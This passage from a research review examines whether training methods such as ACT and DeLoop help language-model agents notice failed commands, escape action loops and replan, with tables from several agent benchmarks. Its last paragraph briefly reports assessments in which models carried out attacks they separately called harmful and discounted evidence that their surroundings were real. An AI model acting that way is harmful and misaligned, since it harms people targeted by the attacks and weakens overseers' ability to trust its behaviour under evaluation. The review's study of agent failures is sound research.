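It is much less clear whether ACT taught the agent to do this. ACT's pairs come only from states in expert trajectories, and this training never carries out the alternatives. Training may present "put spoon 2 on the dining table" as the worse of two options, but it doesn't show the model the environment's reply and make it choose again. Unless the expert's own runs include failed commands, ACT gives the agent no practice at reading the reply "Nothing happens."

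The run doesn't fit the claim well. At step 5, the agent had just cleaned the spoon and was standing at the sink, an ordinary expert state. ACT should have prepared it to prefer walking to the table, but it chose the wrong action. It chose correctly at step 8, after three failures, in a kind of state that ACT doesn't cover.

A defender can answer that the two states are nearly the same. The failed commands changed nothing, so at step 8 the agent was still at the sink holding the clean spoon, and the better action was still the same. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly will sometimes choose wrongly at step 5 and correctly on a later attempt. If ACT makes each attempt more independent of the last, it could shorten loops without teaching anything specific about failure. This is plausible, but the spoon agent's reasoning relies heavily on the failures, which suggests that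 it was doing more than making a fresh attempt.

The recovering agent had also been trained with RL. In the March version, the RL stage uses the same expert states as ACT and rewards the model for writing the expert's next action, so it wouldn't have given the agent practice at recovery either. Liu and colleagues don't specify the reward for this stage in the October version. If the agent was rewarded for finishing tasks in the simulator, it would have seen many commands fail, and RL would be the more obvious source of the skill.

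The recovery could also have come from the original model. Qwen3-8B can already reason about where it is, and it completed more than half of ALFWorld's familiar tasks when prompted to think first. To find out which stage is responsible, one could give the same history, up to the third failure, to five models: the original model, the model after ACT, the cloned agent, the agent trained with imitation and RL but no ACT, and the agent trained with the full pipeline. Repeating this with a few hundred histories would give a recovery rate for each model. Liu and colleagues report neither a recovery rate nor a loop rate.

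In March, *Agentic Critical Training* credited ACT outright for the example, with a caption explaining that the model uses its reasoning "to diagnose the root cause" and break the loop. In October, it more cautiously called the trace "consistent with" the training, which is a fair description.

The shirt example has even less support. The March version claims that ACT makes the agent aware of whether a product page meets the user's requirements, so that it can back out and search again. But the only run it prints is the cloned agent's purchase of the 55-dollar shirt. It doesn't show an ACT agent turning back when given the same request.

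ACT's pairs might not even train the agent in that direction. On most product pages in the demonstrations, the human worker goes on to choose options and buy. If the model suggests going back to the search page there, ACT rewards it for preferring to continue. To reward going back, ACT would need a demonstration in which the worker opened an expensive product and left. The results page, one step earlier, offers a better opportunity, because the worker may have clicked a 45-dollar shirt where the model suggested a 55-dollar one. Choosing between those two would teach the agent to compare prices, but only if price was the main difference between them. Someone could count how many WebShop results-page pairs differ mainly in price.

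### Could learning to judge improve acting in general?

The best reply to these doubts is that a model that learns to judge whether an action suits the situation may also do so in situations the training never covered. The large gain from ACT alone in the March version is some evidence for this, as is the improvement in the robot controller after its model learned to judge grasps.

More direct evidence comes from programming. In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write many solutions to each of several thousand coding problems, and ran them to see which passed the tests. They then showed the model four programs at a time, including at least one correct and one incorrect, and used GRPO to reward it for ranking the correct ones higher. The training never rewarded the model for writing a correct program, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking's single-attempt success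 rate on new problems rose from 65.4 to 68.5 per cent.

Supervised training on the same rankings improved the model's judging but not its programming. Jiao and colleagues conclude that RL on the model's own judgements transfers the skill from judging to programming. For the grasps, supervised training in judging helped without RL, so this isn't a general rule. Unlike ACT's labels, Jiao and colleagues' labels came from running the programs. A program that passed the tests was correct, whereas the expert's action in ACT may differ from the alternative without being better.

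Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, trained a model in an order closer to ACT's. The model first learned to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, for 145 training steps, and then learned to solve problems itself, for 105. A second model spent all 250 steps on solving. The first model scored 3.7 points higher on average in mathematics and 4.5 points higher on tests in other subjects, and its mathematical answers were 42 per cent shorter. With the same total number of steps, the judging stage helped more than the solving practice it replaced.

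The model that had learned to judge also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind. Duo and colleagues attribute this to the model rejecting bad ideas before writing them down. If ACT works the same way, it would mostly help the agent avoid mistakes, and only rarely help it recover from them as dramatically as in the spoon example.

None of these experiments requires an agent to interpret a failed command. They add to the evidence from the success rates that ACT improves the choice of actions in general, but they aren't evidence that it teaches recovery.

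### What imitation does to general reasoning

ACT may also help by protecting an ability that imitation damages. Expert trajectories in ALFWorld consist of short commands with little or no reasoning, and a model that copies thousands of them may get worse at thinking a problem through. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking Qwen3-8B models trained only on ALFWorld and giving them two question sets, MATH-500 (mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The ranges are standard deviations over three runs:

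| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without reasoning | 78.60 ± 0.33 | 42.93 ± 1.09 |
| Original, with reasoning | 86.93 ± 0.74 | 51.52 ± 1.89 |
| After imitation | 87.00 ± 0.33 | 44.61 ± 0.95 |
| After Early Experience | 86.86 ± 0.25 | 51.85 ± 0.63 |
| After RL | 87.07 ± 0.77 | 52.36 ± 1.32 |
| After ACT | 87.73 ± 0.19 | 53.37 ± 0.63 |

Imitation lowered the GPQA-Diamond score by 6.91 points, or about 14 of the test's 198 questions. That is almost as low as the original model scored when it answered without reasoning. ACT's improvement over the original model is fewer than 4 questions and could easily be chance. On MATH-500, all the trained models are within a point of the original, so the damage from imitation did not extend to all reasoning.

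The cloned model kept reasoning. In one physics example from March, it wrote 37,924 characters, going back and forth between half-remembered estimates before guessing wrong, while the ACT model reached the correct answer in 10,669. In a geometry problem, the cloned model wrote more than 80,000 characters and was wrong again. The ACT model correctly answered one half, but its printed explanation wrongly describes the region as a rectangle turned by 45 degrees, which is true only when the original rectangle is a square. Rewarding the right choice can produce correct answers without sound arguments. Both examples were hand-picked.

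Other researchers have also found that SFT erodes earlier abilities more than RL does. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports this for language models and simulated robots, with more forgetting the further the trained model's outputs diverged from the original's. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. The model learned the new task faster with SFT than with RL, but SFT disrupted more of the internal circuits behind its earlier abilities. The paper also questions whether divergence in the outputs fully predicts forgetting.

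Early Experience complicates this explanation, because it is also supervised training but did not lower the GPQA-Diamond score. Its targets contain written reasoning, so the damage may come from copying actions without reasoning rather than from SFT itself. A developer who only wants to protect the model's reasoning could perhaps add explanations to the demonstrations.

If imitation makes it harder for a model to think about an unexpected reply, and ACT prevents that, ACT could improve recovery without training on a failure. The spoon agent would then be using an ability that Qwen3-8B had from the start and the cloth agent had lost. This would explain the contrast between the two runs better than the idea that ACT taught a new skill.

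But the score of 53.37 comes from a model trained only with ACT. The agents in the main results were then trained by imitation, on the same kind of bare commands that lowered the score to 44.61. ACT would have to make the model's reasoning robust enough to withstand that second stage. Measuring the model's GPQA-Diamond score after both stages would be a simple first check.

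## What has been measured: repeated actions, outdated plans and recovery

Most of the results so far are success rates, and a success rate can rise without the agent getting better at noticing that its last command failed. Liu and colleagues, for example, do not report a loop rate for ACT. Other researchers have counted repeated actions, changed the environment halfway through a task, and measured how often agents that get stuck still finish. Few of these experiments test agents cloned from expert trajectories, so they are better evidence about language-model agents in general than about imitation.

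### How DeLoop counts a loop

*DeLoop*, published in October 2026, compares each step of a run with all the earlier ones. If $a_t$ is the tool call at step $t$, with differences in formatting removed, and $o_t$ is the reply, then step $t$ is a looping action when

$$(a_t, o_t) = (a_i, o_i) \quad \text{for some } i < t$$

A run loops if it contains at least one such step, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

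The cloth run becomes a looping run at step 10, when the agent repeats its put command and again gets "Nothing happens." The 40 repeats after that don't affect the loop rate, which doesn't measure how long a loop lasts. The shirt run doesn't count as a looping run, so an agent could overspend on every purchase and still have a loop rate of zero.

The main test is CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools. In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and found one at position (3, 0). It did not mark the server as visited, so two more searches returned the same position.

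Agents get 30 turns per task. In the standard setting, the software shortens the history whenever it passes 4,096 tokens. It keeps the instructions and the six latest messages, and the model itself summarises the rest. Before any training on loops, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of tasks with its full history and in 57.3 per cent with the shortened one. Forgetting explains only part of the looping, because in 25.2 per cent of runs the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context.

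### Training an agent on its own escapes

The DeLoop training method builds each preference pair from a single run. The rejected answer is the looping action, and the preferred answer is the first later action that is a different call and doesn't loop. In the server example, the repeated search is rejected and marking the server as visited is preferred. Training presents both as possible next steps from the history just before the loop. If the agent never escapes a loop, that loop produces no pair.

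The method needs no expert, reward or judge. About 83 per cent of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs, which a developer filtering by outcome would have thrown away.

The model then trains on the pairs by direct preference optimization, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

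Here $x$ is the history before the loop, $a^+$ is the action that escapes the loop, $a^-$ is the looping action, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\beta$ was 0.05.

At the start, the bracket is zero and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Over training, the average log-probability of the escapes fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the looping actions fell from −40.6 to −132.6. The bracket is then $-7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9$. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 4.25, for a loss of about 0.014. The loss fell because the loops became much less likely, even though the escapes became less likely too.

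Imitating the escapes works much less well. SFT on the same 8,000 escapes, without the rejected actions, left loops in 37.7 per cent of tasks. Adding an imitation term for the escape to DeLoop's loss raised the loop rate from 6.1 to 27.0 per cent. The escapes became far more likely, as intended, but so did the looping actions, whose log-probability rose from −40.4 to −28.7. Making a good action more likely can evidently make a bad one more likely too, perhaps because the two share much of their wording.

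This table compares several methods for Qwen3-8B on 300 new CodeGym tasks. The history is shortened in every row but the last:

| Training or prompt | Tasks with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 25.1 | 15.0 |
| Prompted reflection when stuck | 55.3 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| SFT on solved runs | 42.7 | 21.3 | 10.6 |
| RL with a penalty for each looping action | 15.0 | 24.7 | 6.4 |
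| DeLoop | 6.1 | 25.9 | 4.7 |
| DeLoop with a higher learning rate | 0.7 | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| Loop pairs from other environments only | 55.3 | 31.3 | 15.1 |
| DeLoop plus pairs from other environments | 10.1 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| None, with the full history | 29.0 | 31.7 | 12.2 |

A control with random pairs supports DeLoop's method. Che and colleagues had found that a coin-flip reward reduced looping in ALFWorld as much as a true reward did, so any training might have reduced looping. DeLoop trained a model on pairs of random actions from the model's own runs. On a separate set of 128 tasks, the untrained agent looped 66.1 per cent of the time. The rate was 69.5 per cent after training on random pairs and 9.4 per cent after the same number of updates on real loop pairs.

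SFT on solved runs also reduced loops slightly. That agrees with Li and colleagues' failure table, in which software agents looped less after imitation than before it. But the order of training matters. In another small test, the loop rate was 6.5 per cent after DeLoop alone, rose to 29.7 per cent after SFT on solved runs, and fell to 2.3 per cent after a final round of DeLoop. ACT may have the same problem, because it puts its critical training before imitation. ACT trains something different from DeLoop, and its gains in success survive the imitation stage, but nobody has measured whether any effect on loops would.

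### Why fewer loops need not mean more solved tasks

DeLoop removed nine tenths of Qwen3-8B's looping runs, and the share of tasks solved rose by 0.8 points, or about two tasks in 300.

The agent mostly learned to stop earlier and give a final answer. The researchers let each model choose the next action at 250 points where the untrained agent had looped. DeLoop lowered the share of repeated actions from 15.6 to 6.0 per cent and raised the share of final answers from 3.6 to 24.0 per cent. The share of actions that matched the recorded escape stayed near 20 per cent.

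Those early answers were no worse than the untrained agent's later ones. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. Both agents succeeded in 30.1 per cent of their runs on those tasks, but the trained agent took 2.7 steps and the untrained agent took 13.0. The shorter runs save money on tokens, but they don't count as recovery.

Shorter runs also have fewer opportunities to loop, so the headline figure overstates the improvement. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell from 69.1 to 29.2 per cent. This is still a large improvement, but it is a 2.4-fold reduction, compared with 9.4-fold in the headline figure. In the extreme case, the version with a higher learning rate almost never looped because it gave up after 1.6 steps, and it solved fewer tasks than the untrained agent.

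Success can also rise with almost no change in the loop rate, as it did on CodeGym after training only on loop pairs from other environments. Success there rose from 25.1 to 31.3 per cent. That gain is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent, so it may be partly luck.

Runs with loops fail more often. For the untrained Qwen3-8B, 85 per cent of looping runs failed, compared with 68 per cent of the others. But difficult tasks probably cause both loops and failures, and removing the loop doesn't make the task easier.

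DeLoop did raise the success rates of larger models. It lowered Qwen3-32B's loop rate from 38.5 to 12.9 per cent and raised its success rate from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose by almost the same amount, from 45.1 to 52.3 per cent. Each gain is under two standard errors, but together they are fairly convincing. After training, the 32B model still took 8.8 steps per task, nearly twice as many as the 8B model, so it seems to have taken useful actions in place of repeated ones.

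Fewer loops did not always mean more success. The 14B model looped less after training on the 8B model's pairs than after training on its own (9.3 against 12.3 per cent), but its success rate was 44.3 per cent, slightly lower than before this training. It also trained on more than three times as many pairs when it used the 8B model's, which may have taught it to stop too soon.

The ALFWorld results follow the same pattern. Training the 8B model on pairs from several environments halved its loop rate, from 55.2 to 27.6 per cent, and it solved one more game out of 134. Training the 32B model only on CodeGym reduced its loop rate much less, from 64.9 to 54.5 per cent, but it solved 12 more games.

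### Does the record of a call prevent repetition or invite it?

DeLoop also tested how Qwen3-8B uses its history by sampling the agent's next action at 300 points in CodeGym runs, with and without the record of its latest completed call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record and 48.8 per cent without it.

This looks like the opposite of Gumaan's result, in which the text of a failed call made six small models more likely to write that call again, but the experiments differ in at least three ways.

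The first is that Gumaan's calls came from a script, whereas the CodeGym agent had chosen the call itself, so deleting the record of the call returns it to the point where it made that choice. Deletion had the same effect when Gumaan let a model make its own mistakes.

The calls also differed in their outcomes. Most completed calls in CodeGym return something the agent wanted, so it has no reason to repeat them, whereas a failed call leaves the task unfinished.

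The third difference is size. Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, against 8 billion here, and the tendency to copy shrank with size within each of Gumaan's model families. Another experiment by the DeLoop team suggests that copying is weak in the 8B model. At 150 points where the agent had looped, they varied what the context contained about the repeated call:

| What the context contains | Samples that make the call (%) |
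|---|---|
| The history before the agent first made the call | 73.7 |
| The same, with a note that the agent proposed the call but didn't run it | 73.9 |
| The same note, with the result the call would return | 29.0 |
| The full history, with the call and its result | 16.5 |
| The full history, with the call and its result deleted | 53.3 |

Mentioning the call didn't change how often the model repeated it, but giving its result did. In a similar test, a one-line paraphrase of the record worked nearly as well as the original text (17.6 against 15.3 per cent repeats). A model that copies its context should repeat more when the exact wording is there. This evidence against copying isn't conclusive, because a call that already has a 74 per cent chance has little room to become more likely.

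The two findings are therefore compatible, but neither covers the cloth run, where a model of this size repeats its own failed command. The same table for put commands that returned "Nothing happens." would help with that case.

Keeping a good record isn't enough to stop loops over a whole run. Agents given summaries that listed every action they had taken, or warned them about repeats, still had loop rates between 50 and 63 per cent.

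### Loop and recovery rates in other models

*TIDE* (February 2026) measures something closer to the length of a loop. It defines a cycle as a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, and counts an action that changes nothing as a cycle of one step. If the agent immediately repeats a cycle, the repeated actions count as looping. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that are looping. In the cloth run, this would be 41 out of 50 actions, or 82 per cent.

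*TIDE* covers 17 models, none of them newer than 2025. None had special training on the test environments. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | ALFWorld, loop ratio | ALFWorld, solved | WebShop, loop ratio | WebShop, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.4 | 8.6 | 17.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.3 | 52.1 | 36.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 62.1 | 5.7 | 20.8 |
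| GLM-4-32B | 0.0 | 37.9 | 0.1 | 25.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.5 | 50.7 | 9.2 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 80.7 | 0.0 | 43.2 |

GLM-4-32B almost never looped but still failed most of its tasks in both environments. Larger models within a family generally loop less, as *TIDE* concludes, but Qwen3 is an exception on FrozenLake, a grid puzzle, where its loop ratio rose from 32.0 per cent for the 4B model to 37.7 per cent for the 30B.

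The ALFWorld column is the most interesting for the imitation argument. The success rates are consistent with a test of 140 games, in which one run like the cloth run would add roughly 0.6 points to the loop ratio. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, at 0.3, can hardly have had any. An ordinary small Qwen model therefore doesn't seem to get stuck in ALFWorld the way Liu and colleagues' cloned Qwen did. This is mild evidence that imitation is to blame, and it goes against what Li and colleagues found for software agents. The comparison still lacks a loop ratio for the cloned agent, which matters because the cloth run may have been the only time that agent got stuck.

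DeLoop's figure of 55.2 per cent for Qwen3-8B in the same environment is consistent with this, because it is the share of runs with at least one repeat, whereas *TIDE* counts individual actions. DeLoop's agent also had a shortened history.

The best figures on recovery come from *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, February 2026), which tested models on a game where they travel from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links, with at most 30 clicks. The prompt lists every page the model has visited so far. A game contains a loop if the model visits any page twice, and the recovery rate is the share of games with loops that the model still wins.

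| Model | Level | Games with a loop (%) | Of those, won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Easy | 13 | 62 |
| Kimi K2 | Medium | 73 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Medium | 73 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | Hard | 86 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hard | 92 | 12 |

One passage in the paper gives Claude Opus 4.5's recovery rate on hard games as 1 per cent. That can't be right, because the model won 18 per cent of these games and only 8 per cent of them had no loops.

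Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B looped equally often, but Kimi K2 recovered nearly twice as often, a difference that the loop rate alone would not show. Gemini 3 won every hard game in which it didn't loop, but this measure exaggerates the importance of loops. A player who reaches a dead end has to go back, which counts as a loop, and a quick win ends the game before a loop can occur.

These were leading models in early 2026 and stronger ones have replaced them, so the percentages are probably out of date. The best score on hard games, 29 per cent by Gemini 3.1, is probably out of date too.

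Ziomek and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for picking the link that leads to the target in the fewest clicks. Like ACT, this method rewards the right choice at a single step. Success rose from 22.5 to 67.5 per cent on easy games, but reached only 4.6 per cent on medium games and stayed at zero on hard ones. Better single choices were enough when the target was three or four clicks away. However, the result comes from one small model, and its training games needed at most six clicks, while hard games need seven or eight.

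### Plans that no longer fit the world

A program can easily detect a repeated call, but it is harder to tell whether an agent has noticed that the world differs from its plan. One approach is to stop a run at the moment when noticing matters. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects such moments from real agent runs. In one, an agent has to message two people about their passwords. It clicks on Mark Johnson's name, but the click fails and the window still shows the chat with Mike Chen. The agent carries on as if it had switched chats and sends Mark's message to Mike.

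The researchers gave each frozen moment to 13 models, asked for the next action, and had another model grade the response. After an unexpected result like this one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted against the evidence in front of it 20.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 38.5 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 55.1 per cent. When the history contained repeated actions, roughly as the cloth agent's did at step 10, the rates for the same three models were 32.5, 34.5 and 35.1 per cent respectively.

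These models are now old. The rates also overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues chose moments where other agents had gone wrong. The grader agreed with people only about three quarters of the time. But the design is good and would suit ACT well, since one could freeze the cloth run at step 10 and compare the agent before and after each stage of training.

STT-Arena (Hui and colleagues, May 2026) tests how agents handle outdated plans over whole tasks. Its 227 tasks include the insulin delivery to the clinic that cuts its hours. For each task, the researchers prepared a plan that would work if nothing changed and a trigger that changes the environment partway through. One agent wrote out the original plan as a sequence of calls, and a second ran it to confirm that the trigger went off and the plan failed. An agent that follows its first plan to the end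 should therefore always fail.

Of the tasks, 197 still have a solution after the change, and a program checks the final state. The other 30 are impossible, and the agent passes by telling the user so. Each model had up to 50 turns and three runs. This table gives the percentage of tasks passed, with the first column averaged over the three levels of solvable task:

| Model | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | All tasks |
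|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.8 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.8 | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.4 | 63.3 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 20.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.7 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| 4B model, SFT on unedited runs | 19.5 | 47.0 | 23.1 |
| 4B model, SFT on edited runs | 19.6 | 61.1 | 25.1 |
| The same, then RL | 21.5 | 64.4 | 27.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 20 existing models tested. More attempts raised scores, but no model reached 50 per cent even when one success in eight attempts counted as a pass. Agents coped fairly well with an expired deadline or a vehicle at the wrong depot, but did worse when priorities changed, a route closed or one failure caused others.

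An agent can fail a task even after noticing that the state has changed. By comparing successful and failed runs, Hui and colleagues identified three types of failure. In *stale-state execution*, the agent keeps to its old plan and repeats similar calls without checking the current state. In *misdiagnosis*, it sees that something has gone wrong but settles on the wrong cause, like the agent that reformatted a passenger number when the passenger needed a visa. In *missing verification*, it changes its plan once and stops without checking the result, like the agent that delivered 320 of 500 vaccine doses. Only stale-state execution could plausibly be a failure to notice the change. Hui and colleagues call it a dominant failure, but they don't count how often each type occurred, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the failure came from not noticing the change and how much from replanning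 badly.

The training result is a good test of whether demonstrations can teach an agent to check. Hui and colleagues collected 2,212 successful runs and had a language model edit them in three stages, one for each type of failure. In the edited runs, the agent diagnoses an error before retrying, looks at the state again after a change, and checks the outcome before finishing. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these runs with SFT, followed by RL.

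The trained model's overall score was two and a half times Qwen3-4B's. SFT alone produced nearly 90 per cent of the gain, which supports the view that imitation can teach recovery if the data include it. The trained model beat six of the nine large open models but scored below all five closed ones, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that it outperforms frontier models.

The editing more than halved the number of tool calls, from 32.7 to 15.3 per task, but left the score on solvable tasks almost unchanged (19.5 and 19.6 per cent). Almost all of the two-point difference in overall score came from the 30 impossible tasks, where an agent gets credit for giving up. Those tasks also account for over two fifths of the gain from the whole pipeline. The agent's score on solvable tasks doubled across the pipeline, so it learned more than how to give up, but most of that improvement came from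 ordinary SFT on successful runs. The training and test tasks came from the same generator, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with its style.

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts recovery into the training data more directly. When a scientific tool returns an error, the training example keeps the failed call and the error message, followed by a corrected call to the same tool. Error-free demonstrations lack such examples. The 8-billion-parameter agent gained 6.7 points on the paper's benchmark, but that gain came from training on the whole dataset, including examples without errors.

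Training against loops is somewhat at odds with training for a changing world. An agent should look up the clinic's hours a second time if they may have changed. DeLoop's rule exempts such repeated calls when the reply is new, and the trained Qwen3-8B remained more willing to repeat a call that had returned different results before. But it made such calls in only 36.1 per cent of samples, down from 51.7 before training. The rule also counts a sensible second lookup as a loop if the hours turn out not to have changed. A developer who trains against loops should probably also test the agent on something like STT-Arena.

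### When an agent sees the problem and carries on

The clearest evidence that models can notice a loop and still fail to escape it comes from the Wikipedia game. Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games by Gemini 3 and 18 by Claude Opus 4.5, including the models' written reasoning. The models looped in more than 60 per cent of these games, and in nearly all of those they wrote that they were revisiting pages. They often still kept alternating between two pages until the game ended.

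Gemini 3 did get out of a loop in one game. It went from "Parthenon" to "Athens" at step 9 and again at step 15, giving much the same argument each time. At step 26 it was back at "Parthenon", wrote that it had been stuck in a loop around Athens, chose "Ephesus" instead and won. In another game, looking for the Indian village of Rojhuwas, it spent most of steps 8 to 30 going between the pages for Bawal and Rewari, the two places most likely to list the village.

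In that second game, the model may have failed to use information it had, or it may not have found a better move, perhaps because the link it needed looked unpromising. A prompt reminding the agent that it is looping would not help in either case. In CodeGym, the loop rate was still 58.7 per cent with such a reminder.

Strongly trained models can also act against their own judgments outside games. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that telling a model its target was real did not make it attack less often, although the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, found that models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Neither assessment isolates imitation as a cause.
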